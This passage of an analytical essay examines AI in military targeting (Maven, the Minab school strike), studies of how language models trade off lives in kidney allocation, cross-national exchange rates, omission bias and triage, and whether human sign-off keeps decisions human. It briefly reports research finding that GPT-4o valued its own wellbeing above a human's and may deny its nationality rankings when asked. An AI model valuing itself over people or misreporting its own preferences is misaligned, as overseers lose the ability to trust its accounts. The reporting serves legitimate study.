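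The Pentagon could clear up much of this by publishing its inquiry. Central Command received the independent findings in April, an official told CNN in a report carried by Egypt Independent. The official attributed the delay to a need to examine failures going back years. In July, lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not announced a release date.

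The school could have been hit without Maven or any other AI. The wrong label would still have been in the database, and planners working from a printed list could have chosen the same building. In 2021 American forces killed civilians in Kabul in a mistaken strike, and the later review traced what the human analysts had seen and assumed.

If Bloomberg's sources are right, though, Maven may have made the error harder to catch. It cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes, which may have left people less time to examine each site. Some staff at Central Command also trusted its recommendations too much and, according to Focus.ua, expected it to find outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the source data or for detecting flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike. The two accounts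 are compatible. Palantir had built a system to combine intelligence, and some users believed it was also checking that intelligence, which is a form of scope creep that would leave no trace in the software.

The military has since begun using Maven for some of that checking. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. It made dozens of adjustments to Maven and added open-source data on where civilians are, according to 72news.ru's *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*, a third-hand account of Bloomberg's reporting. The system now looks for further evidence of what a building is used for.

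The new checks are an improvement if they work, because the school at Minab had been online for years and an automatic search might have found it. They also expand Maven's role again, this time on purpose. Officers may come to treat the absence of a warning as proof that a site is safe to strike, but a clinic with no website would also produce no warning. Some officials told Bloomberg privately that a repeat of Minab is still quite likely. The military could measure the risk by adding known schools and clinics with outdated labels to a test list and counting how many the new checks miss.

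### The facts in a strike decision, and the values

The error at Minab was factual. The building was a school, which anyone standing outside could have seen. But a commander who knows all the facts about a target still has to decide whether to attack it.

| Question | Kind of question | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Is this building a military site? | Factual | Recent images, local records, observers |
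| Is the man inside the commander? | Factual | Surveillance, intercepted calls, witnesses |
| How many civilians would the strike kill? | Factual, but a forecast | Data on who is there, past strikes with the same weapon |
| How much would his death weaken the enemy? | Factual, but very hard to check afterwards | Evidence from comparable cases |
| How sure must we be before we strike? | Evaluative | A judgement about how bad each kind of mistake is |
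| Would the civilian deaths be excessive? | Evaluative | A judgement about how much the military gain is worth |

The last question is the legal test of proportionality. The laws of war forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". They provide no formula for weighing one against the other. Lawyers usually ask what a reasonable commander would have decided, but two reasonable commanders can agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether the harm would be excessive.

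Suppose software gives a commander two options, with perfect estimates for both. If she strikes tonight, she has a 90% chance of killing an enemy leader, and six civilians will die. If she waits until morning, a strike would kill only two civilians, but there is a 30% chance that the leader will have left, in which case she will not strike. Waiting therefore gives her a 63% chance of killing him (0.7 × 0.9) and 1.4 expected civilian deaths (0.7 × 2). Striking tonight raises the chance of killing him by 27 percentage points and adds 4.6 expected civilian deaths. Over many such choices, that comes to about 17 more dead civilians for each additional leader killed. The software can calculate this ratio, but it has no data that could show whether 17 deaths are too many.

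An army can avoid facing this question each time by fixing the number of civilian deaths it will accept in advance, as Abraham's sources say Israel did for junior militants. The value judgement then becomes a setting, and each strike seems to require only a forecast and a comparison. A fixed number restrains reckless officers and gives investigators something to examine. American commanders in earlier wars also used such numbers to decide which strikes needed a more senior officer's approval. Used this way, a number adds scrutiny. But if officers treat every strike below it as acceptable, nobody considers whether killing a particular man at that moment is worth the civilian lives it would take.

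War on the Rocks instead treats legal compliance, including proportionality, as demanding but fairly well defined, and places the open-ended judgement in the decision that follows. In British doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether the military could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser asks "should we?" The article's example is a commander responsible for scores of deaths who is also in secret ceasefire talks. A strike would be lawful, but it would almost certainly end the talks. This useful distinction adds a second value judgement to the one inside the legal test. But proportionality is well defined in the article's example only because someone has already set the "proportionality thresholds" that the strike falls within.

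### The case for speed

Commanders have serious reasons for wanting these systems. A mobile missile launcher can fire and drive away in minutes, and if targeting takes hours, it may fire again at a city. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign against Iran, said that AI tools cut some work from hours or days to seconds, allowing "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". There is also more data than any human staff could review. A former Ukrainian deputy defence minister told the BBC that AI analyses more than 50,000 video streams from the front every month. Better information about where civilians are could save lives, and an army that refuses the technology may have to fight one that uses it.

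Precision is a weaker part of the argument than it first appears, because a guided missile can land within a few metres of its coordinates and still kill a classroom of children if those coordinates are a school's. The value of speed also depends on the target. A launcher may be gone in ten minutes, but the building in Minab had stood in the same place for years, and planners had prepared for the first day of the war. They may have wanted to hit many sites at once to keep surprise, but this gave them no reason to rush the checks beforehand. If AI saves hours of work on moving targets, a military could use those hours to check the fixed ones.

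Cooper also said that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". This may well be true, and it is compatible with everything that people have alleged about Lavender and Minab. An officer who approves a name after 20 seconds, or approves a school as a target because it is labelled a base on the screen, has still made the final decision. The ship incident is better evidence for human control, because people did stop the operation, but they did so by going back to examine the intelligence. Experiments on automation bias can test how often people in that position catch errors. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told Arab News that AI leaves humans responsible for mistakes but obscures their feeling of responsibility, which could make them more willing to use force.

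War on the Rocks accepts much of this criticism and concludes that militaries should redesign oversight. It argues that they can't keep their present methods of review and also work at the speed AI allows, so allied governments should agree now on which judgements stay with people. It also proposes using AI to strengthen the review. One system could continually challenge targeting recommendations, testing each one against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. Others could find precedents or warn that a strike would anger an ally.

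The article acknowledges that software may shape which options a commander sees, that questioning its reasoning may use up the time it saves, and that people may defer to the reviewing system as readily as to the first one. It treats these difficulties as design requirements rather than reasons to give up. This is persuasive on matters of fact, provided the reviewing system has its own sources. At Minab, a second system that read the same database would have found the same wrong label. On matters of value, such a system could remind a tired commander of the ceasefire talks, but she would still have to decide how much they matter.

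The case for redesign also takes the tempo of strikes as given. War on the Rocks divides 24 hours by the thousand strikes widely cited for a single day and gets about 86 seconds per decision. That is the average gap between strikes, but each check can take longer because teams can work in parallel and can check fixed sites long before a war begins. If a proper check of one building takes two hours, one specialist working twelve hours a day would need 167 days to check a thousand buildings. Ten specialists, the size of Central Command's civilian-harm team before the cuts, would need 17 days.

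## What do language models do when asked to weigh one life against another?

nH Predict produces an estimate and Maven produces a list of targets, and the people who use them still have to judge whose life or health matters more. A language model will supply that judgement too if someone asks for it. Give it two patients and one kidney, and it will name a patient.

Researchers have asked models to weigh one life against another in many invented cases. People already ask chatbots for moral verdicts, so it matters what the verdicts are and whether rewording the question would reverse them. In these studies, a model's "preference" means a pattern in its answers, whether or not the model wants anything.

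### Two patients and one kidney

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a task that earlier researchers had given to people. Two patients are eligible for one kidney, and each profile lists the patient's age, how many alcoholic drinks they had per day before diagnosis, and how many family members depend on them. The patients differ in only one respect in nine of the 14 pairs, and in several respects in the other five. One pair sets a 90-year-old who drank no alcohol against a 32-year-old who had two drinks a day, and another sets a 32-year-old with two dependants against an 18-year-old with none. Each model answered all 14 pairs 60 times, for a total of 840 answers per model.

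When the patients differed only in age or drinking, the models mostly agreed with the majority of people, favouring the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They matched people's choices less closely on dependants. People tended to favour the patient with more dependants, while Claude 3.5 Haiku usually chose the patient with fewer and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose inconsistently.

The larger difference between people and models was in how much their answers varied. People chose the less popular patient in 17.31% of their answers. Among the eight models with a reported figure, the rate ranged from 0.24% for Llama 3.3 70B (two answers out of 840) to 6.19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The study reports 2.98% for GPT-4o, but its table of that model's answers implies about 0.1%. These figures count departures from each group's own majority, not from the human majority, so a model that always chose the patient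 most people rejected would score zero.

In a second experiment, 289 people and the models compared eight types of patient, who were 30 or 70 years old, rare or heavy drinkers, and either healthy or in remission from skin cancer. People generally put age ahead of drinking, but they would sometimes choose an older patient over a young heavy drinker with a history of cancer. Many models put drinking first. Some models also made no trade-offs, and used other traits only when the patients matched on the most important one. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker.

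A third set of cases included some that earlier researchers had designed to divide people. The models matched the human majority when every consideration favoured the same patient, but often disagreed with it when the considerations conflicted. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and the hours a patient would work afterwards, and less to time on the waiting list and obesity.

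Some of these patterns were fragile. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave drinking priority over age when they could see their earlier answers, but did the reverse when each question came in a fresh conversation. The tests of temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers, also produced an odd result. In one pair, GPT-4o chose the lighter drinker all 60 times at the standard setting and the heavier drinker all ten times at both a lower and a higher setting. Lowering and raising the randomness should not both reverse a unanimous answer, so something else about the test probably changed, and that pair deserves little weight.

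### Why it matters if a model hides disagreement

Suppose that over several years doctors choose which of two patients gets a kidney in a thousand similar cases, and 17% of the time they choose the less favoured type of patient. Those patients get about 170 kidneys. If every hospital follows one model instead, those patients may get almost none. The model has in effect turned a majority view into a rule without exceptions that nobody decided to adopt.

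There is a good case for uniformity, since two patients with identical records should arguably get the same treatment, and a patient whose chances depend on who is on duty also has a grievance. A transplant authority can reasonably settle on one rule, but people argue over it before it takes effect, and the losing side can ask for a review. A doctor who gets a firm answer from a model sees no sign that one person in six would have chosen the other patient, so she has less reason to reconsider.

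Each model's figure comes from asking that model the same question 60 times, so it measures randomness within one system, while the human figure measures differences between people. A single doctor might be just as consistent if someone asked her the same question 60 times. Dickerson and colleagues reply that hospitals would put their questions to a single system over and over, so patients would face that system's spread of answers. This is a fair point about consequences, though it doesn't remove the difference in what the figures measure.

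The researchers repeated the 14 pairs with a third option, to flip a coin, which avoids part of this problem because one person can decline to choose. People used the coin across most of the pairs. The models rarely did, and even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used it most, did so much less often than people. The researchers then replaced the coin with other ways of not choosing, such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information". The wording made some difference to Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the models still nearly always picked a patient.

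A coin flip is defensible when two people have equal claims, because it gives them equal chances. Asking for more information is often better, since a profile with three facts leaves out most of what a transplant team would want to know.

### What training on human answers changed

Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four open models (trained them further) on 3,960 kidney decisions by 132 people, then tested whether the models could predict 1,320 other decisions by the same people. Qwen-3-14B improved most, with its accuracy rising from 58% to 77% when it had to pick a patient and from 45% to 66% when it could also flip a coin. The models also became more like the human participants in how they treated drinkers and patients with dependants.

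A decision tree, a much simpler method trained only on these data, scored 78% and 64%. So the language models' general knowledge seems to have added little once human examples were available.

Before training, none of the four models ever chose to flip a coin. Training led them to do so often, but did not teach them when. More than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where people had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where people had flipped. A doctor who treated a model's coin flip as a warning would therefore often stop at the wrong cases.

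Accuracy is also an awkward training target when people disagree. If people split 70 to 30 over a pair, a model that always gives the majority answer will be right 70% of the time. A model that reproduces the split, answering one way 70% of the time and the other way 30%, will be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Training for accuracy therefore rewards a model for always giving the majority answer, which hides the disagreement. The researchers suggest training models to match the whole distribution of human choices instead.

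### How to calculate an exchange rate between lives

The kidney study compares patients one pair at a time. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and two American universities, tried to extract from language models a full scale of values that could be used to compare a number of lives in one country with a number in another.

They began with forced choices. A prompt describes two states of the world, asks which the model would prefer, and tells it to reply with only "A" or "B". The researchers usually put each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options. They then gave each outcome a utility, a number that stands for how strongly the model tends to choose it. Because answers vary, they treated each utility as a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The chance that the model chooses x over y is then

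P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ converts the gap between the two means, measured against the spread, into a probability. A computer searches for the means and variances that best fit the recorded answers.

Next, they fitted a curve for each group of people, showing how utility grows with the number of lives N:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Because of the logarithm, each doubling adds the same amount, so going from one life to two counts as much as going from 100 to 200. The slope a measures how much the model's choices respond to the number of lives, and b is how highly it rates a single life, because ln 1 is zero.

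Suppose a model assigns N lives a utility of 2 ln N in one invented group, A, and 2 ln N + 2 in another, B. One life in B then has a utility of 2, the same as about 2.7 lives in A, because 2 ln N = 2 when N = e. If every outcome's utility has a variance of 1, the model would choose one life in B over one in A about 92% of the time, but ten lives in A over one in B about 97% of the time.

With equal slopes, the general formula for the exchange rate is

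e^((b_B − b_A) / a)

The slope is in the denominator of an exponent, so it strongly affects the exchange rate. If the gap in b stays at 2 but the slope falls from 2 to 0.5, the rate rises from 2.7 to about 55 lives. A model can therefore produce an extreme exchange rate when its choices hardly respond to numbers and it has a moderate tendency to pick one group. That would be a serious fault in a system that helps to allocate aid, but a different fault from valuing one nationality 55 times as highly as another.

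If the slopes differ, the rate depends on the number of lives. Suppose U_B is ln N + 2 while U_A stays at 2 ln N. One life in B still counts as 2.7 in A, but a hundred lives in B count as only 27 in A, so the advantage has shifted from B to A.

### The GPT-4o result

By this method, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. It ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. Mazeika and colleagues found that it also valued one atheist's life about as much as the lives of ten Christians. GPT-4o rated its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues add that the model may deny ranking nationalities when asked directly.

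Those figures come from one model and are best treated as historical. More broadly, the paper claims that larger models have more coherent preferences. Across 23 models and 500 outcomes, the probability of a circular preference, in which a model chooses x over y, y over z and z over x, fell below 1% for the largest models. Models' utilities also became more alike as size increased, which the researchers tentatively attribute to overlapping training data.

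Coherent answers are harder to dismiss as noise. But coherence doesn't show where the nationality ranking comes from, or whether it would influence anything except a forced choice. A model could rank countries consistently by, say, how often deaths there appear in its training data.

To check whether the utilities were stable, the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, changed the punctuation and labels, and placed the questions within long software logs. The results for GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini correlated strongly across these versions. This is good evidence that the overall ranking is stable, but weaker evidence for any particular exchange rate, because the experiments' outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth. The order of such a list could stay nearly the same while the gap between the values placed on lives in two countries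 changed considerably.

### The same outcome in different words

A harder test than rewording a scenario without changing its meaning is to keep the possible outcomes the same but change who has to act to bring them about. People judge harm by action more harshly than equal harm by inaction, which psychologists call omission bias. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder tested language models for this bias with 13 pairs of scenarios in a 2025 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), the study found a stronger bias in the models than in people. Their paper, *OMIT the Action*, extends the method to 218 pairs.

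In one of the new pairs, a driver has hit a deer, which lies badly injured on the road. She is with a friend who knows how to kill it humanely. In one version, the friend is waiting for her instruction, and the question is whether she will tell him to kill the deer. In the other, he is about to kill it, and the question is whether she will stop him. Anyone who cares only about what happens to the deer should answer yes to one question and no to the other.

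| Will you have him do it? | Will you stop him? | What happens to the deer | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | He kills it in both versions | Consistent |
| No | Yes | It goes on suffering in both versions | Consistent |
| No | No | He kills it only if he was already about to | Omission bias |
| Yes | Yes | He kills it only if he was waiting to be told | Action bias |

Across eight models, the rate of omission bias ranged from 6.3% of scenarios for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. Larger models showed less omission bias than smaller ones in the same family. For Llama 3.1, the rate was 49% in the 8-billion-parameter version and 11% in the 70-billion-parameter version. Gemini 2.0 Flash also had the highest rate of action bias, at 22.7%, which makes its low rate of omission bias less reassuring.

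The researchers chose these 218 scenarios because they were hard. They had a model answer as a utilitarian, a Kantian and three other kinds of moral philosopher, and kept the cases in which at least two of these personas consistently chose opposite outcomes. Average omission bias was about 30% on the selected scenarios and about 12% on the rejected ones. Most everyday questions are presumably more like the rejected ones. Many of the dilemmas do not involve life and death, such as one about repaying a debt to a relative.

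Another problem with interpreting this test is that "no" always means inaction. A model that leans towards "no" for any reason, including a quirk of its training, would appear biased towards inaction. Wording some of the questions so that "yes" meant inaction would separate a bias towards "no" from a bias towards inaction.

Whatever the cause, the consequences could be serious for a patient. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that advises going ahead with an operation if it is already scheduled but advises against scheduling it if it is not, even though the patient's condition and the risks are the same.

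Omission bias fell on average when the prompt told a model to reason step by step or to state a general moral principle before answering. It rose when the prompt asked for a tentative answer, followed by either the best argument against it or a version of the case with the default reversed. The researchers suggest that a model that has already committed to inaction then rationalises it. Both helpful prompts also increased action bias somewhat, so part of the improvement came from replacing one inconsistency with another.

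### Missed emergencies and needless referrals

Dilemmas about who should get a kidney are rare, but anyone who describes chest pain to a chatbot is asking it to weigh the risk of missing an emergency against that of an unnecessary hospital trip. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) worked out how models make this trade-off when they are given no instructions for it.

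They started from an earlier test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, which had caught only about 48% of clear emergencies while wrongly sending about 10% of other patients to an emergency department. The service might have failed to detect the emergencies, or it might have detected them but applied too high a threshold for referral. To tell these apart, the researchers asked models two separate questions about each case: how likely the patient was to need emergency care, and what the patient should do. As with the hospital's decision threshold, the risk at which a model starts referring patients implies how many needless referrals it treats as being as bad as one missed emergency.

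The models were very good at ranking patients by risk. In the main set of 576 cases, the headline models scored between 0.95 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But their implied cost ratios varied widely between models, and even with how much the same model reasoned before answering. A hospital that switched supplier, or changed a setting to get faster replies, could unknowingly change how many missed emergencies it was willing to accept.

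The researchers told GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly ran ChatGPT Health, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral. The share of emergencies it caught then rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in needless referrals. Much of the failure therefore seems to have come from an unstated value judgement, but some had another cause, because ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's own risk estimates would have allowed at the same rate of false alarms. The researchers could not test the service itself because OpenAI no longer offers that version and has not published its instructions.

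### Equal shares or greatest need

For *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote 208 short cases about patients with rare diseases. Each case had two options that a doctor could defend but that served different values, such as the patient's own wishes and fairness to others. All 11 models they tested put justice first.

The researchers distinguished four meanings of justice: giving priority to the greatest need, correcting a disadvantage, sharing resources equally, and doing the most good overall. If two eligible children are competing for the last place in a drug trial, a lottery treats them equally, while a rule based on need gives the place to the child who is deteriorating much faster. The models overwhelmingly favoured equal distribution over need, so how ill a patient was made little difference to their answers.

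This is hard to reconcile with the kidney results, in which models gave extra weight to years of life gained. Both studies tested four of the same models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. The tasks differ in many ways, but a model with one settled theory of fair allocation should not appear to maximise life-years when given a list of attributes and then appear egalitarian when given a short story about a patient.

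The answers also varied with who was making the decision. Models leaned most towards justice when a committee decided, and shifted towards the patient's welfare when a medical team decided and towards the patient's wishes when the patient did. This may reflect deference to the decision-maker's role. But a committee was the decision-maker in about 60% of the cases, and committees tend to get disputes about scarce resources, so differences between the cases may explain some of the pattern. Changing only the decision-maker's title within a single case would separate the two explanations. Considering the role could also be reasonable, since a committee is responsible for patients it will never meet, while a doctor's first duty is to the patient she is treating.

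### Would any of this happen in real use?

A sceptic can say that a forced choice creates the preference it is meant to measure, because someone who has never compared a Japanese life with an American one will still pick a letter if the only permitted answers are A and B. Mazeika and colleagues found direct signs of this. When models had no clear preference, some always chose "A" and others always chose "B", whichever outcome it stood for. The researchers treated such answers as indifference, and their utilities fit better when they averaged over both orders. They also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest utility just over 60% of the time. That is well above chance if there are many options, but the measured utility still failed to predict many of the answers.

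This objection weakens the exchange rates most. A number derived from thousands of one-letter replies does not establish that GPT-4o would have sent an ambulance to the wrong person. But a bias too small to notice in one conversation could matter if an agency used a model to sort a million applications, and asking the model whether it was biased would not reveal it. The finding about indecision holds up better, because the kidney study gave models the option of not choosing and they seldom took it. The triage results are closest to real use. People do ask chatbots whether to go to hospital, and the low detection rate came from a product that was on the market, although the patients were invented.

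People are inconsistent too. Psychologists have known about omission bias since at least 1990, and people disagree about who should get a kidney and change their minds about hard cases. This weakens the larger study of omission bias, which had no human comparison group. It shows that models contradict themselves, but not that they do so more than the doctors they might assist. The 2025 study did compare models with people and found the models worse, but it used only 13 scenarios. Asking someone else is also a partial remedy for human inconsistency. If larger models' utilities converge, a second opinion from another company's model may be less independent than it appears.

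Supporters of these systems can also point out that nobody needs to rely on a model's default values, because a hospital can write its allocation rule into the prompt. The triage study is good evidence for this, since GPT-5.4 followed the stated cost ratios closely even with minimal reasoning. The two Claude models adjusted in the right direction but too little, especially at the extremes, and the smallest models hardly adjusted when they answered without reasoning first. A hospital would therefore have to test the exact model and settings it planned to use.

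An explicit rule removes much of the worry about unstated cost ratios, but only for the cases it covers. If the rule is to favour the patient who will gain the most years of life, and two patients would gain the same number, the model will probably still pick one out of habit, unless the rule covers ties.

Yamin and colleagues also describe a method in which the model only estimates the risk, and ordinary software makes the decision by comparing that estimate with a threshold chosen by clinicians. Most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated, so the hospital would have to set the threshold using a sample of local cases reviewed by its own doctors, and recheck it as its patients or the model changed.

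## Does a human sign-off keep the decision human?

A hospital that lets software turn a risk estimate into a recommendation will usually still require a doctor to approve it. Insurers and armies describe their own systems in much the same way. Their records list a person as deciding every case, but a signature doesn't show whether that person actually made the judgement.

### What a reviewer needs

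Suppose software recommends sending a patient home and a doctor has to approve the discharge. Her approval counts as a decision only if she could have found out that the recommendation was wrong and refused it. She needs enough time to look at the case and information that did not come from the software, such as the patient's own account, because a doctor who sees only a score has nothing to check it against. She also needs to know enough medicine to disagree, and to be able to disagree without risking her job or missing a target.

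The Israeli officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name did not have time to review it properly. naviHealth's staff may have known enough to question the algorithm's dates, but they allegedly faced discipline if they strayed from them. The clinicians who must confirm every refusal in Medicare's WISeR pilot have the training to do so, but the rule does not guarantee them enough time or the freedom to disagree.

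Official policies often require less than this. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, so an agency can comply with their wording by having a person click to approve each decision. Fourteen stress that staff may use their discretion. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, which none of them defines precisely. They suggest that reviewers should be able to override the algorithm, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information. Green's summary of these requirements does not mention time for review, which is probably the most expensive thing to provide.

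### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias can lead people to do nothing because a machine raised no alarm. For example, a nurse might walk past a grey, sweating patient because the software has not flagged him. The bias can also lead people to follow a machine's advice when the evidence points the other way, and most of the experiments with doctors test this second mistake.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggested ratings were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

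| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced readers got more than half of the scans that the tool had mislabelled wrong. The radiologists saw a suggestion every time, so the drop in accuracy does not measure how much worse they did than they would have done alone. A clinic would also be unlikely to keep using a tool that was wrong 30% of the time. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found a milder effect when it compared people's readings of medical images before and after they saw an AI's opinion. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students).

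*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each answer, they saw the answer from CORA, a language model that searches medical literature and cites its sources. They judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. In total, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

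In the study, CORA was right and the physician was wrong in 171 of the 736 decisions. The reverse was true in 48.

| How the final answer is reached | Correct |
|---|---|
| Physician alone | 70.8% |
| Physician after seeing CORA's answer | 82.6% |
| Someone who accepts CORA's answer every time | 87.5% |
| Someone who always picks the right answer if either had it | 94.0% |

The physicians did much better with CORA than without it, but their review lowered its accuracy. Most of the loss came from distrust. They kept a wrong answer in 61 of the 171 cases where CORA could have corrected them, and gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong. The bottom row is the best argument for keeping physicians as reviewers, because they knew things that CORA did not.

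Citations affected both kinds of mistake. When CORA was wrong and a physician had been right, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign support at random, so physicians who already doubted their answers may have been more inclined to see support for CORA in the sources. The study also had no group that took a second look without CORA, which might have fixed some errors by itself. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that source links make a reviewer independent, since CORA also picked the sources.

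Showing reviewers how a tool reached its answer has a poor record more generally. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not solve the problem.

Review can also do more harm than good. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across the 25% threshold to agree with the AI. These changes corrected 29 mistakes and introduced 38 new ones, the latter in about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not make experts switch from right to wrong more often, but when they did so under time pressure, their estimates were further off. The ratio of corrected to new mistakes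 depends heavily on how often a tool is right, so a hospital cannot assume that the ratio from this experiment applies to its own tool.

### Rejecting good advice

People also ignore machines that are right, as the physicians using CORA did. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors given access to GPT-4 with doctors given only their usual resources. According to *AI Consilium*, access did not significantly improve the doctors' reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a second trial by the same group, GPT-4 improved doctors' decisions about patient care but slowed them down. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but the trial did not show that doctors and AI together did better than the AI alone.

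American judges often override risk scores too. Green cites evidence from several places that judges frequently detain defendants the tool recommended releasing, and are often harsher on Black defendants than on White defendants with the same score.

Calling an override a mistake is easier in a clinic than in a courtroom. A mammogram has a correct rating, but a judge who detains a man with a low score may be considering the danger to a particular victim, which the score omits. The judge may also think a missed offence is worse than the tool's designers assumed. These reasons are a much weaker defence of the racial gap, since anyone offering them would have to explain why they so often count against Black defendants.

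Reviewers have also helped in some cases. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff see a score for how likely a child is to be removed from home within two years, and use it to help decide which families to investigate. Green reports that an evaluation found staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. He treats this as an exception, but unlike most of the experiments, the evaluation covered working professionals making real decisions.

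### Oversight as a licence for weak systems

Green concludes from evidence like this that most people cannot carry out the oversight that policies require of them. He also argues that the policies make matters worse. When officials worry that an algorithm is biased or unreliable, a promise of human review reassures them without improving the algorithm, so the agency can adopt a tool that it would not have risked using without review.

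Green's example is the *Loomis* ruling, in which the court relied on judges' discretion to keep COMPAS scores in check. He argues that there is no reason to buy a score that is only allowed to confirm what a judge would have done without it. A score meant to improve sentences has to change some of them, so the court needed to ask whether COMPAS scores were good enough to do that.

Agencies can also promote an algorithm's accuracy, then point to human review to play down its role when challenged. Austria's public employment service praised the precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get, but called it only a "second opinion" when people objected.

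Green proposes moving the scrutiny to an earlier stage. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm belongs in the decision and show evidence that the planned human review works. The public would then review both before the agency could use the algorithm. If officials do not trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, he says, they should improve it or stop using it.

That last step is hasty, because a tool can need overrides and still be worth having. CORA was wrong in one case in eight, and a good reviewer could have caught about half of those errors. But the real physicians fell well short of that reviewer, which supports Green's demand for evidence. He also accepts that better designs might improve human oversight, and says that how much they would is an open empirical question.

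### The nearest human takes the blame

A reviewer who cannot control a system may still have to answer for it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When a complex system fails, this person takes the blame, which protects the system and the people who built it.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Maintenance workers accidentally cut off the flow of water in a cooling circuit, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The control room did not directly display a crucial water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which was full. Thinking there was too much water, they switched off the emergency pumps, and over a third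 of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. She agrees that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but the designers had left them without the reading they needed, and the managers had ignored trouble with clogged filters for weeks.

Green reports a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although he had himself admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective had done careless work, but the chief and the vendors had chosen to give him that system.

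Blaming the machine can also draw attention away from the people who decided how it would be built and used. Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that when people explain a failure by calling a system "autonomous", they hide the permissions, training and deployment that other people chose.

Some operators are still responsible for what they approve. A doctor who had an hour to review a case, the full notes and the freedom to refuse can fairly be held responsible for her decision. If her manager gave her forty files a day and a target for agreeing with the system, he should bear most of the responsibility.

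### Choosing from a list that software wrote

Even a careful and independent reviewer may have less control than she thinks if software chooses which options she sees. In the earlier example, Ruth, Maria and Daniel needed the same intensive-care bed. Suppose the software shows the doctor only the two patients at greatest risk, Maria and Ruth. She wants to save as many years of life as possible, so she compares them carefully and picks Maria, who stands to gain 6 years to Ruth's 4.8. Daniel would have gained 10, but she never saw his name, and the log records her decision as a free choice with no override.

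Software can influence a decision even when a person makes it. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public made simulated decisions about bail or sentencing. Seeing a risk score led participants to give risk more weight relative to other considerations. Even an accurate score can therefore change how much someone thinks risk should matter, without the person noticing.

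People can keep more control when they set the options and software makes the final choice than when the roles are reversed. If doctors list three acceptable treatment plans and software picks the one with the earliest appointment, the software cannot choose a plan the doctors would reject.

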